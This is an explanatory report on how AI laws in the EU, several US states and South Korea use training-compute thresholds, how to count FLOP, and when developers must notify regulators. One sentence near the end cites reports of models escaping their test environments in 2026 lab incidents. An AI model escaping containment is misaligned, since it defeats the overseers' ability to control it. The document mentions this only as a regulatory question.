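# What developers must report, and when, after an AI training run crosses a compute threshold

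## Compute thresholds and the laws that use them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law places extra duties on the developer of an AI model. Developers train a large model by running software through a vast body of text, images or other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, step by step, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Since 2023 the US federal government, the European Union, South Korea and three US states have each written a training-compute figure into a law or an executive order. Their main thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations, but the duties attached to them vary much more.

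### Training compute and the FLOP

Training compute is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The legal thresholds are totals for the whole of training, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies regardless of how fast a developer trains. Chipmakers use almost the same abbreviation for operations per second, a measure of speed, and the two are easy to mix up.

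Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed in practice. Ten thousand such chips would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. Reaching 10^26, the threshold in the American laws, would take them about 290 days, or 100,000 chips about 29 days. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), citing the research group Epoch AI, put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run in the tens of millions of euros.

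### Why lawmakers chose compute

The main attraction of compute is that a developer can estimate it early. A large run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and someone has to buy or rent them and schedule their use, so the developer has a fair estimate of the total before the run begins and can keep a running count during it. The finished model's abilities are much harder to predict. Developers can't test for dangerous abilities until there is a model to test, so a duty that depended on the results could not begin before then. A compute threshold lets a law impose duties during training, before anyone has tested the model. It also spares most of the industry, since a company that trains small models can easily tell that it is far below the threshold.

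Compute is only a proxy for what lawmakers worry about. Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold tends to cover more and more ordinary models and miss small, capable ones. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised the problem of small models when he vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost of at least $100 million, and Newsom objected that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

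Legislators have tried several fixes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws through June 2026, describes an earlier version of New York's bill with a separate, lower tier for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. The tier was probably a response to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 at a reported cost of only $6 million, though the full cost of the work behind it seems to have been much higher. New York dropped the tier before the bill became law. A pending Michigan bill would instead cover developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for a model and more than $100 million on compute for all their models over the previous twelve months. That would include a cheap model from a company with a large research programme, but spending is no better a measure of danger than FLOP.

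### The regimes compared

The American threshold, which is older than the EU's, comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government at 10^26 operations. CSIS traces most of the state bills' thresholds to that order. It also finds that EU negotiators, who were writing their chapter on general-purpose models at about the same time, used the order as a benchmark, though they settled on a figure one-tenth as large. In the table, "large" refers to the revenue test explained below.

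| Regime | Training compute | Revenue test | Who owes the duty | In force from | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Provider of the model | 2 August 2025 | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026; threshold under review |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million, for most duties | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | 1 January 2026 | In force |
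| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | As in California | As in California | 1 January 2027 | Enacted, not yet in force |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | As in California | As in California | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Enacted, not yet in force |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, set by decree | None for this duty | AI business operator | 22 January 2026 | In force, with a grace period of at least a year before fines |
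| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 | None | Companies developing, or intending to develop, such a model | October 2023 | Lapsed in January 2025 |

The dates and revenue tests for the three states come from the July 2026 version of a summary of these laws kept by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. South Korea's Act leaves the compute figure to a presidential decree, which the government can amend without the legislature. Operators of systems above that figure must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry. The United Kingdom has relied on voluntary agreements with developers, and neither Japan's 2025 AI promotion law nor China's 2023 rules on generative AI services use a compute trigger.

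CSIS cites Epoch AI estimates that, as of May 2026, three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen with between 10^25 and 10^26. These are probably undercounts, because developers seldom publish their training compute and outsiders can estimate it only where enough other details are public. On these estimates, lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would increase the number of models in scope from three to around eighteen.

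### The EU presumption of systemic risk

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which would make it a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, gives two ways for a model to enter this category. Either it has high impact capabilities, which the authorities assess with technical tools and benchmarks, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. METR notes that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can therefore exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it.

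The EU also has a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses it to help decide whether something counts as a general-purpose AI model, together with a test of whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of such models must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though some requirements are relaxed for open-source releases. Notification and incident reporting are required only for models with systemic risk.

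The Act states the systemic-risk duties in broad terms, and the voluntary Code of Practice gives the detail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Meta has declined to sign, and companies that don't sign must show by other adequate means that they comply with the Act.

### The review of the EU threshold

The 10^25 figure dates from the 2023 negotiations, and pressure to change it began before the rules on general-purpose models applied. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments in September on plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, as well as a mechanism for rebutting the presumption.

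Progress since then has been slow. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed the threshold review among the Commission's priorities for the year, citing an internal note that the news service MLex had seen. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a new figure. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the existing threshold in the following months. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* still describes the threshold as "currently under review", but no amendment had followed by early December 2026, so the figure remains 10^25.

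The EU has since amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers uses of AI in areas such as product safety. In the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the only amendment to the chapter on general-purpose models concerns how the Commission assesses codes of practice. Articles 51 to 55, which contain the threshold and the providers' duties, did not change. The law firm Steptoe also concludes, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, that the regulation neither suspends nor defers the obligations for general-purpose models.

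The Omnibus also kept the Commission's power to change the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that doesn't require a new vote on the AI Act. Parliament and the Council of member states have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months. A developer planning a run would therefore normally have a few months' warning of a new threshold.

The AI Office has begun enforcement under the old threshold. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August.

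### Two tiers in the US states

The three state laws include the compute figure in their definition of a frontier model, so developers have no presumption to rebut. California's legislators considered and dropped a clause under which the attorney general would have reported to them on dangerous developers outside the law's scope. Even with that clause, the legislators would have had to pass another statute to cover those developers.

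The states sort companies into two tiers. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. In California, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, which the law defines as a specific set of serious failures, but only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework.

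A new lab that raises enough money for a training run above 10^26 FLOP but has little revenue stays in the lower tier, regardless of how capable its model is. The law does not cover a company that has never begun such a run, even if the company is rich. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a frontier developer that first passed $500 million in 2026 would become a large one at the start of 2027 without having trained anything new. The EU presumption has no revenue test, so it applies to a small company with a very large model just as it applies to Google.

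### Four kinds of duty

The most direct duty is to tell a regulator that a model has crossed the compute threshold or will cross it. The EU requires this of every provider of a model with systemic risk, and the European Commission ties the duty to development, so a provider cannot wait until launch. The lapsed federal scheme in the United States also called for reports on planned or ongoing training. Illinois has a related filing requirement that applies to operating a frontier model in the state, not to training alone. From January 2027, a large frontier developer will need a current disclosure statement on file with the state, renewed every year, to operate such a model there.

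Other duties recur on a schedule. Large frontier developers in California send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. "Catastrophic" means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The summaries can cover unreleased models that the public may not know about. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028.

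The American states and the EU differ most on publication. All three state laws require large frontier developers to post a frontier AI framework on their websites, explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Signatories of the EU Code write comparable documents but send them to the AI Office, and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. European regulators can therefore expect to read a good deal that the public does not, while American state officials will get much of their information about a model from public documents.

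The EU and all three states require incident reports, the duty least tied to compute. The threshold determines who must report, but the deadline depends on the incident, which may happen long after training ends. To meet this duty, a developer needs to know only whether it is above the threshold, but for an EU notification it also needs to know when it crossed the threshold or could first have foreseen crossing it.

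## Counting a run's compute and dating the crossing

A developer can calculate the day a run crosses a threshold from the number of chips it uses and the fraction of their peak speed they reach. Deciding what to count is harder because the laws differ on which computation belongs in the total. They also leave some doubt about who is responsible when one company continues training another's model.

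### Counting by chips

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods of estimating training compute. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the average fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve. A developer that adds chips partway through applies the formula to each period and sums the results. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Training took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50 per cent utilisation, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

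A frontier run is far larger. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of an H100, and runs them at 40 per cent utilisation. They deliver 4 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. The developer plans to stop at 3 × 10^26 operations.

| Total reached | Time in seconds | Time since the start | What the total means |
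|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 2,500 | 42 minutes | EU guideline figure for a general-purpose model |
| 10^25 | 250,000 | 2.9 days | EU presumption of systemic risk |
| 10^26 | 2.5 million | 29 days | Threshold in the three state laws |
| 3 × 10^26 | 7.5 million | 87 days | Planned end of the run |

A slow start delays these dates. If only 50,000 chips are ready for the first ten days, the run passes 10^25 after 5.8 days and 10^26 after about 34 days.

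An H100's peak speed roughly doubles when it works with eight-bit numbers instead of sixteen-bit ones, and the guidelines count operations the same way at any precision. If the chips in the example ran twice as fast by using eight-bit numbers, they would pass 10^26 in about two weeks. Developers also have chips repeat some calculations to save memory. Developers may leave these repeats out of the count under the guidelines, so one that uses the hardware's own utilisation figure, which includes them, may date the crossing a little early.

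### Counting by parameters and data

The other method starts from the design of the model. For many language models the approximation is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as the run above. Training would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 16.7 trillion. Repeated data counts each time it is used. In another of the European Commission's examples, the developer made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, which counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

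The approximation applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. If a trillion-parameter model uses 50 billion for each token, putting the full trillion into the formula overstates its compute twentyfold.

The formula also omits the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of text the model reads at once. The guidelines treat this work as negligible when the number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in that text. Practically every language model meets that condition, so the wording is probably a mistake. The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which the guidelines cite for the formula, uses the model's width instead of its number of parameters. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents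 each token. A model with a width of 16,000 would reach the limit at about 190,000 tokens, and some current models can read more than that at once.

### How accurate the estimate must be

Providers in the EU may use any method to estimate compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent and document their assumptions. In the worked run, a 30 per cent error in the estimated chip speed would put the 10^25 crossing between 2.2 and 4.1 days after the start, and the 10^26 crossing between days 22 and 41. The range narrows once training begins and the developer can measure the speed.

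The margin matters most for runs that end near a threshold. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP is below the EU line, but the true figure could be 1.17 × 10^25 without exceeding the permitted error. The European Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total before the large run begins and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to keep monitoring both actual and expected compute. The definitions in the three state laws include no estimation method or margin of error, so a California developer with an estimate just under 10^26 has no official tolerance to rely on.

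### What belongs in the total

In California, the compute total must include the first training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" the developer carries out later, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to favour the more successful attempts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also treats the threshold as cumulative. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) have the same rule. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's amended text on 27 March 2026.

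For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission says providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For the lower threshold of 10^23, it counts only compute that contributes directly to changes in the model's parameters.

| Computation | State laws | EU guidelines, for 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
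| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Training the larger model behind a distilled one | Not mentioned | Need not count |
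| Training separate models that score outputs during reinforcement learning | Not mentioned | Need not count |

Synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model, can add a lot to a run's compute count. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the guidelines count the compute for generating all 100. Suppose a trillion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens of private text, and the developer trains a 50-billion-parameter model on the best trillion. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the 10 trillion tokens require about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Training the small model takes only 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The small model is above the EU threshold almost entirely because of the generated text, most of which the developer discarded. The compute used to train the trillion-parameter model doesn't count toward the small model's total.

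The state definitions leave the same case open. They list what the total "shall include", so the list need not be complete, but a developer at 9 × 10^25 operations has no guidance on whether another 2 × 10^25 spent generating text would bring it into scope. Reinforcement learning also generates many attempts that the developer never uses. Those attempts probably count in the states, because the laws name reinforcement learning, and the EU rule on discarded samples supports the same reading.

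The *FRONTIER Act*, a US House bill from July 2026, counts compute in nearly the same way as the states do but refers to "substantial modification" instead of "material modifications". It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as releasing its weights (its trained parameters) or adding a feature. Such changes may need no training compute, so the term fits awkwardly into a rule for counting operations.

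### Crossing the line after release

Later training counts towards a threshold, so a model can be below it at release and pass it months later. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 1.5 × 10^25 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then releases the model at 8.5 × 10^25. Six months later, it begins another round of reinforcement learning, planned to use 2 × 10^25 operations. The model reaches the state threshold after 1.5 × 10^25 of these, which would take the cluster in the worked example 4.3 days, or 8.7 days at half the utilisation. The updated model's total is 1.05 × 10^26.

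Smaller clusters can do the same at the EU threshold. If a provider releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and keeps training it on 1,000 of the same chips, its training compute will pass 10^25 FLOP after 29 days.

EU law leaves some room to argue about whether training after release counts. A recital of the AI Act refers to methods that enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment", which a provider might read as ending the count on release day. In its guidelines, the European Commission rejects that reading in practice. It treats everything the provider does after the start of the large pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle, and expects the provider to monitor compute throughout. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

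It is also unclear how to count several versions of one model. Suppose a provider trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and makes two specialised versions, each with another 1.5 × 10^24. Each version totals 9.5 × 10^24, below the threshold. If all three are one model, as the Commission's broad notion of a lifecycle implies, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The principle that compute counts if it contributes to a model's capabilities supports separate totals, since training one version adds nothing to the other's capabilities.

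### When another company modifies the model

The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The test is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. In its FAQ, the Commission says it expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

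For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a third is 10^26 FLOP, which a modifier would need the whole cluster in the worked example for 29 days to reach. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it must use a third of the legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 otherwise. The same cluster would reach the higher of these figures in 23 hours. Since developers seldom publish their training compute, a modifier may face a limit thirty times lower than the one based on the actual figure.

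A modifier that meets the test on a model with systemic risk takes on the systemic-risk duties, including notification. Its ordinary documentation duties cover only the modification. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's service without holding the weights, the European Commission decides case by case who has modified the model. Control over the weights may be an important factor.

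The one-third test leaves a gap when the original model is just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 crosses the threshold, but the addition is only 31 per cent of the original, so the second company is not a provider under the indicative test. The first company's own total remains below the threshold because it did not do the extra training. Neither company would have to notify the Commission based on these figures alone, although the Commission could still find the change significant or designate the model as one with systemic risk.

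California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have used a fixed figure, covering any fine-tune of a covered model that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California Assembly's analysis, *SB 1047*. That is close to a third of the original model's training compute if the original used 10^26 operations, but only a tenth if it used 3 × 10^26, so the bill would have caught more modifications of the largest models than the EU test does. But a modifier would have needed to know only its own compute and whether the original was a covered model.

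The laws that the three states eventually passed have no separate test for companies that modify existing models. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another modifies it using 2 × 10^25 more. The total is above 10^26, but neither company used that much, and California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use". That suggests neither company qualifies. However, the definition of a frontier model adds the original run to the modifications a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", without requiring that the earlier model be the developer's own. On that reading, the second company is a frontier developer, and a small firm could become one by lightly fine-tuning a freely available frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with the laws' focus on a few large developers.

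California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified version of a frontier model. *More on SB 53*, a commentary on the measure, points out that the text does not make clear what happens when the company that modified the model is unaffiliated with the original developer.

### Becoming a frontier developer

California and New York cover a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. The company in the worked example therefore becomes a frontier developer on the day its run begins, 29 days before the total reaches 10^26. Its budget and chip reservations would be good evidence of its intent. A company that planned to stop at 8 × 10^25 would become a frontier developer when it decided to continue past 10^26, or at the crossing if it went over by accident.

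Suppose the company abandons its run on day 20, after about 6.9 × 10^25 operations. During the run, its intention to use the required compute was enough to make it a frontier developer. Its status afterwards is less clear, because it has not used that much compute and no longer intends to. A regulator could argue that the company still qualifies because it had that intention when it initiated the training. The question matters in practice only for companies that have never completed a frontier model, because the definition covers any company that "has trained" one, with no time limit.

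The abandoned model is probably not a frontier model, since the definition requires that it "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, so the company could release it without a transparency report. The same wording creates some doubt about the company's duties during the first 29 days of a run that continues. The company is already a frontier developer, but many of its duties concern "frontier models", and on a literal reading it doesn't have one until the total passes 10^26.

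The Illinois Act is worded slightly differently. It covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using the required compute, and it doesn't mention intention. A company that stopped on day 20 could argue that it never used that much compute and so was never covered. But that reading would make the word "initiates" almost redundant, since a company would meet the definition only after its run had passed 10^26. The US House bill also omits intention. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the threshold definitions in the three state laws "materially identical", which is fair for any run that passes 10^26.

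Stopping on day 20 would make little difference under the EU presumption, because the run passes 10^25 on the third day and reaches almost seven times that amount by day 20. To stay below the threshold, the company would have to stop within 2.9 days. Even then, it might have had to notify the Commission, because the duty also covers crossings that a provider can foresee.

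## Notifying the European Commission within two weeks

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes that threshold or "it becomes known" that it will. A developer planning a large run may therefore have to notify the Commission before training starts. The notice is short, and the provider can also use it to argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk category.

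### When the two weeks begin

The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the provision, ties the duty to notify to a model having high impact capabilities, but a provider does not have to test its model first. According to the European Commission's guidelines, only two events currently require a notice: a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or another company modifies a systemic-risk model heavily enough to become its provider. A company that matched the best models in the world with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would not have to notify the Commission, although the Commission could still designate its model as posing systemic risk.

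*Recital 112* in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains the early deadline. Providers allocate compute in advance, so they know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. Early notice lets the AI Office see which models are coming and start talking to their providers. The recital describes this as especially important for open-source models, because safeguards are harder to apply once anyone can download the weights.

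The recital mentions only the end of training, but the guidelines also consider the planning and allocation that happen before the large pre-training run. A provider whose advance estimate is above 10^25 FLOP should therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of making it. A provider with a lower estimate should notify the Commission once it can foresee crossing the threshold.

The table applies this to the cluster from the earlier example, whose 100,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. The last row is for 1,000 of the same chips. Days count from the start of the training in question.

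| Situation | Clock starts | Last day to notify | Compute by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider estimates 3 × 10^26 FLOP a month ahead | 30 days before the start | 16 days before the start | None |
| Provider makes the same estimate on the eve of the run | 1 day before the start | Day 13 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Provider decides during a run planned for 8 × 10^24 FLOP to continue to 3 × 10^25 | Day 2 | Day 16 | 3 × 10^25; training ended on day 9 |
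| Provider plans more training for a model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to pass 10^25 | 10 days before the start | Day 4 | 9.1 × 10^24 |

A cluster this large reaches the threshold so soon after training starts that foresight barely changes the deadline for a provider that estimates late. If the two weeks began only at the crossing, the deadline would be day 17 instead of day 13. Foresight matters more for slower runs. A provider with 10,000 chips passes 10^25 FLOP after 29 days, so counting two weeks from the crossing would give it until day 43.

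The guidelines leave some doubt about exactly when the two weeks begin. Article 52 refers to when it "becomes known" that a model "will" meet the requirement, whereas the test in the guidelines is whether the provider can reasonably foresee that this is "reasonably likely". That is a lower standard, so a provider accused of filing late could argue that the Commission has rewritten the Act. The guidelines also don't fix how long before the run a provider must make its estimate. A company could delay the formal calculation until the last moment, although a contract for 100,000 chips signed six months earlier would be good evidence that it could foresee the result. Two weeks is the outer limit, and a provider that already has its figures is supposed to file "without delay".

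The duty to notify began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission counted the two weeks from that date for providers that had trained, were training or were planning to train a systemic-risk model for later release in the EU, so they had until 16 August 2025 to notify. Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. This extension covers a model's entire lifecycle, including later training, so a provider could argue that it also applies to an updated version of an early-2025 model.

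### What the provider has to send

Under the Act, the notification must include enough information to show that the model meets the requirement. The guidelines specify two items: the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. For the run in the example, the estimate would be "3.0 × 10^26 FLOP". The description could explain that the provider expects to run 100,000 chips for 87 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

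Two significant figures suggest more precision than the Commission expects. With the permitted error of 30 per cent, a reported 3.0 × 10^26 could mean anything from 2.1 × 10^26 to 3.9 × 10^26. That whole range is far above the threshold, so the error does not affect the model's classification.

Providers must submit the notice through EU SEND, a secure document platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The same platform handles requests for reassessment, incident reports and later safety documents. Another Commission page gives a dedicated e-mail address for providers that need to notify and says that practical guidance is available.

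The guidelines' list does not include test results, a risk assessment, a description of the training data, the location of the chips or a release date. A provider that files before training would not yet have much of this. The list covers what a notice should contain "in particular", so the Commission could ask for more. Still, a provider that accepts the classification can probably file a notice of a page or two. The Commission must protect any trade secrets it receives.

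Filing early does not bring forward the provider's other systemic-risk duties, which begin when the model meets the condition in Article 51. In the example, that is the third day of training, even if the provider filed a month earlier.

### Arguing that a model is an exception

A provider can argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The most direct way is to show that the model lacks high impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must provide the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

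Because the notice may come before the model exists, the Commission accepts forecasts. A provider can submit the benchmark scores it expects, which it might extrapolate from smaller models trained in the same way. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the model's architecture, size, data, training techniques and expected use of tools. A provider that contests the classification therefore has to disclose much more at this stage than one that accepts it.

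The Commission considers both how far the compute exceeds the threshold and the model's actual or predicted capabilities. The provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and with mediocre expected scores has a much better case than the provider of one trained with 3 × 10^26. The Commission does not treat "the most advanced models" as a fixed level of ability, so as the best models improve, a model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP falls further behind them and its provider's case gets stronger.

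This could somewhat reduce the need to raise the ageing threshold. But the Act describes a successful argument as exceptional, and if tens of ordinary models pass 10^25 FLOP, their providers would all need the exception. The Commission would have to examine each case and give reasons for each decision, which is probably more work than raising the threshold once.

The Commission does not accept safety measures as an argument that a model poses no risk. For example, a provider might say that its model could help with cyberattacks but that its filters block such requests. The Commission would still treat the model as posing that risk, and the filters as part of how the provider should manage it.

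Submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and allow it to respond and to see the Commission's file. A rejection confirms that the systemic-risk duties have applied since the model met the condition, so a provider that waited for the decision before assessing its model's risks would already be in breach.

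If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially or the information it gave turns out to be substantially wrong or incomplete. That could easily happen when a decision relies on forecasts. For example, a provider that predicted a benchmark score of 40 per cent would have to notify the Commission again if the finished model scored 75 per cent, and the Commission could then reverse its decision.

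### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can also designate a model without a notice from its provider, for example when the provider should have notified it but didn't. In that case, the systemic-risk duties apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission may fine the provider for the missing notice.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of business and individual users. The Commission can therefore cover a small but very capable model, or one that is unusually widely used. The provider of such a model had no reason to notify the Commission, so its duties start only when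 the Commission informs it of the designation.

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reported in summer 2026 that the panel had recently held its first meeting, about a year after the notification duty began to apply.

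Providers can ask for reassessment no earlier than six months after a designation under Annex XIII, and they must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission designated a model on 1 March 2027, the provider could first apply on 1 September. If the Commission then maintained the designation on 1 December, the provider could apply again from 1 June 2028. A rival's release of much more capable models might count as a new reason, since the designated model is compared with the state of the art.

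Article 52 offers this procedure only for designations under Annex XIII. A provider that filed a notice and failed to rebut the presumption has no right to reassessment after six months, even if its arguments relied on forecasts and the finished model turns out weaker than expected. It can still send the Commission new test results, but the Act does not require the Commission to reconsider.

### Models that never reach the EU market

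The duty applies to companies outside the EU that place a model on the EU market. They must appoint a representative in the EU before release, but the notice may be due months earlier, when they may not yet have one.

The duty to notify is less clear before release, or if no release follows. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a literal reading, a developer could not owe a notice for a new model before releasing it, because neither definition would apply yet. That reading would give little effect to the words about a threshold that "will be met". The Commission assumes instead, in its guidelines, that the duty covers models that a company is training, or plans to train, with a view to placing them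 on the EU market. The recital supports this reading because it describes the notice as a valuable way to anticipate such releases.

Under this interpretation, a company that trains a model only for customers in the United States or Asia does not have to notify the Commission. But if a customer builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the developer counts as the model's provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market. If it has excluded that market, the customer becomes the provider. The customer would presumably have to notify the Commission of a training run it did not carry out, and might not know how much compute the run used.

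A developer may have to notify the Commission even if it keeps the model inside the company. The guidelines treat a model as on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines do not define "essential", but an unreleased model that checks every answer from a public chatbot would probably qualify. A model that only helps the company's researchers write code is a harder case, especially if the code later becomes part of a product.

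Incidents in 2026 made this a practical question as well as a technical one. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, argues that the Act focuses on placing models on the market and so leaves a gap for powerful models still in internal testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports similar doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape their test environments.

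The Commission counts training as part of a model's lifecycle, so if a provider releases a model, the systemic-risk duties can cover testing done before launch. That argument is much weaker for a model that the provider never intended to release in the EU.

An abandoned model falls between these cases. Suppose a company plans an EU release, estimates its training compute at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and cancels the project a month later without having notified the Commission. The Commission could say that the notice was due two weeks after the estimate. The company could reply that it never became a provider because it never placed the model on the market. A notice takes little work, so a developer unsure about a future release would probably do better to file one than to test this argument in court.

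### Fines and enforcement powers

Since August 2025, the Commission has been able to accept or reject providers' arguments and designate models. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, demand corrective measures and impose fines, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

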